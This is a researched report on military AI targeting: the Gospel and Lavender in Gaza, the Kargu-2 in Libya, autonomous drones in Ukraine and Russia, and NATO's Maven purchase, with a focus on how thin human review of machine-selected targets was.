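The Gospel turns surveillance data into lists of targets. According to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), which relies partly on press reports, the lists include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Intelligence analysts described power targets as civilian structures that the military attacks to shock civilians into turning against Hamas. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, infers that the software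 links people of interest to places, and that in Gaza the place would often be a militant's family home.

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, has said that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that in the May 2021 campaign a machine produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them. Common Dreams reported that an investigation of the Gospel, an Israeli AI targeting system, drew on seven anonymous current and former intelligence officials. One former officer called the result a "mass assassination factory".

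Lavender looks for people who resemble known militants. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) is based on accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the current war and worked with AI-generated targets. Human Rights Watch believes the system uses positive unlabelled learning. The military supplies data on people it already suspects, and the algorithm works out what they have in common. It then searches for the same traits in the rest of the population, whose status the military has not confirmed. The system rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and officers decide how high a rating makes someone a potential target.

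A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, gives examples of such traits, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. But civilians in a war zone also change phones and addresses. The training data may have made matters worse. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the data included civil defence workers, which would train the software to flag people who communicate as those workers do.

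### What the officers reported

Three of the figures in Abraham's investigation have become well known, and they rest on different evidence:

- Four of the officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. This was the peak, and it counts people marked, not people attacked.
- The officers put the error rate at about 10 percent. This came from a manual check of several hundred names about two weeks into the war, after which the army approved sweeping use of the lists.
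- One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., reported spending about 20 seconds on each target.

If the error rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked. The true number could be higher, because the check covered one sample at one time. B. said that officers lowered the threshold when targets ran short, and that broader definitions of a militant included police and civil defence staff. One officer spending 20 seconds on each person could have approved the whole list in less than nine days of nonstop work.

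A related program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked people by their phones and alerted officers when they reached a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

### The Israeli military's reply

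The military rejected this account. The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024) carries its full statement, which describes Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The military also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected civilian harm case by case. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

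The Israeli military's denial that it uses AI to identify operatives is hard to reconcile with a public presentation from February 2023. In it, the head of data science and AI at the military's Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that rates people by their likely links to militant groups. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology.

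The statement about directives is more plausible. The military was describing its rules and the officers were describing their practice, so both could be accurate. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, adds that even on the military's account the software would reasonably count as a decision-support system.

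Later reporting has covered who died in more detail than how officers checked the lists. In *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham and his editor recall that +972 Magazine revealed an internal Israeli intelligence database in 2025. The database implied that at least 83 percent of Gaza's dead were civilians, or nearly five civilians for every militant. This figure covers every kind of attack, so it does not measure Lavender's accuracy. It could be consistent with a 90 percent success rate, because a strike on a correctly identified militant at home can also kill the militant's family.

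Other reports in 2025 concerned the data behind such systems. In September, Microsoft cut off some of Unit 8200's cloud services after +972 Magazine revealed that the army had stored millions of Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The unit had also built a large language model trained on Palestinian communications, according to a Guardian investigation relayed by Noon Post.

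### Approving a list that the machine supplied

According to the officers, a person still authorised the bombings, but for junior militants the only identity check was to confirm that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice. The army assumed that any woman on the list was there by mistake, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings.

This check could not detect when Lavender had wrongly marked a man. B. said most errors were of this kind, typically because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. B. described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval."

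People had earlier chosen the training data and set the threshold, and one officer had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. But an officer who lowers a threshold decides how many people to attack without considering any of them individually. That would not be target selection in the Pentagon's sense, which requires an individual target or a specific group. If anyone selected these individuals, it was the officer who spent 20 seconds on each, and that officer had little basis for refusing.

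Some of Abraham's sources defended this. One said verifying a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before, and said the machine "did it coldly". Grief and anger do distort judgment, but the argument works only if analysts investigating each case would have been wrong more than one time in ten. It also does not explain why the army stopped looking for the errors it knew about.

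Part of the problem was how people reviewed the machine-generated list. Opinio Juris argues that the recommendations could have been a useful starting point if enough analysts had investigated each one. According to RUSI, reviews as short as those the officers described probably reflect automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets.

Israeli officers had given assurances similar to Cukor's. In his book, Sariel complained of a human "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, but left the decision to attack with people. The Unit 8200 officer who described the tool in 2023 also said that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". According to the officers Abraham interviewed, people still formally made the decisions in Gaza, but this could amount to confirming that a voice was male.

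### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Weapons that choose what to hit after launch, with no person approving the target, are older than modern AI. Israel's Harpy, developed in the 1980s, can circle an area for up to nine hours and dive onto any air-defence radar it detects, according to an article that Rešlová reproduces in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for the International Committee of the Red Cross. The user chooses the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar. Machines were therefore already selecting targets in this narrow way when Cukor said in 2017 that AI would not be doing so any time soon.

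The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) raised the possibility that AI had selected targets in 2020, during an offensive by Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish support, against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. According to the panel, the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

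The panel recorded Turkey's transfer of the Kargu-2 to Libya as a violation of the UN arms embargo. It did not establish that any Kargu-2 attacked without an operator's control, or that one killed anybody. The report lists the weapons with the word "or" between them, so it is unclear which weapon carried out which attack. The "significant casualties" in the report refer to Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, though press coverage took the phrase to mean Haftar's troops.

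Experts read the passage differently. Rešlová cites the analyst Zachary Kallenborn's view that the report "heavily implies" that machine learning was used in the attack, while Jack McDonald of King's College London said only that the drone could operate autonomously. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that the manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone had attacked targets autonomously in Libya. Kallenborn also pointed out that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same under autonomous or manual control, so an observer on the ground could not have told which was in use.

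### Drones in Ukraine that hold or choose a target

Jamming has pushed Ukraine and Russia towards drones that can finish an attack after losing their radio link. In the common version, the operator selects a target on the video feed and locks the drone onto it. If the link fails, software keeps tracking that target and steers the drone into it.

CSIS found that this kind of guidance raised the hit rate of small piloted drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. One or two drones could then do the work of eight or nine. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100. According to Trench Art, such guidance spread widely among short-range drones in 2025 and reached longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

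A drone that only follows its target can still hit something nobody chose. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris.

A drone that picks its own target is different. Its operator sends it to an area, and the software searches for objects that match what it has learned to recognise and decides which to attack. The evidence that either side has used such drones in combat is much thinner:

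- A Ukrainian developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovsky, has described an experiment near Bakhmut in which drones lost contact with their operators, searched for targets and attacked by themselves. Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, retells his account from New Scientist. The developers later found destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers in the area, which is weak proof of what each drone did. The technology has not come into wide use.
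- Ukraine's Hornet drone can "independently select its target" in Russian territory, according to George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. He was describing what the drone can do, and did not identify a strike in which it had chosen alone.
- On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators say that Russia lets AI choose the final target of such drones.

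The Zaporizhzhia case is the best documented, though the public account comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report. They had the kind of physical evidence that the public record on Libya lacks. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that they found an Nvidia computing module and could read its unencrypted object-recognition software. Investigators also studied the remains of drones from several other attacks.

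Code of this kind can show what the drone was looking for, but it is weaker evidence of whether an operator was involved during the flight. The dead were not necessarily the target. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone was trying to reach the petrol station when it crashed into a wall, and that debris killed the three. If the investigators are right, AI chose a target in combat nine years after Cukor's talk, and civilians died in the attempt to hit it.

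### NATO's version of Maven

In March 2025, NATO's communications and information agency bought a NATO version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's military operations. When NATO announced the purchase the following month, it listed targeting among the system's purposes, alongside combining intelligence and speeding up decisions. It said the purchase had taken only six months and was one of the fastest in its history.

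NATO made general commitments on human control in its 2021 AI strategy. Members agreed that humans must be clearly responsible for the AI they use and must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The strategy also calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction", but it does not require a person to approve each target, and it does not specify how long a review should take.
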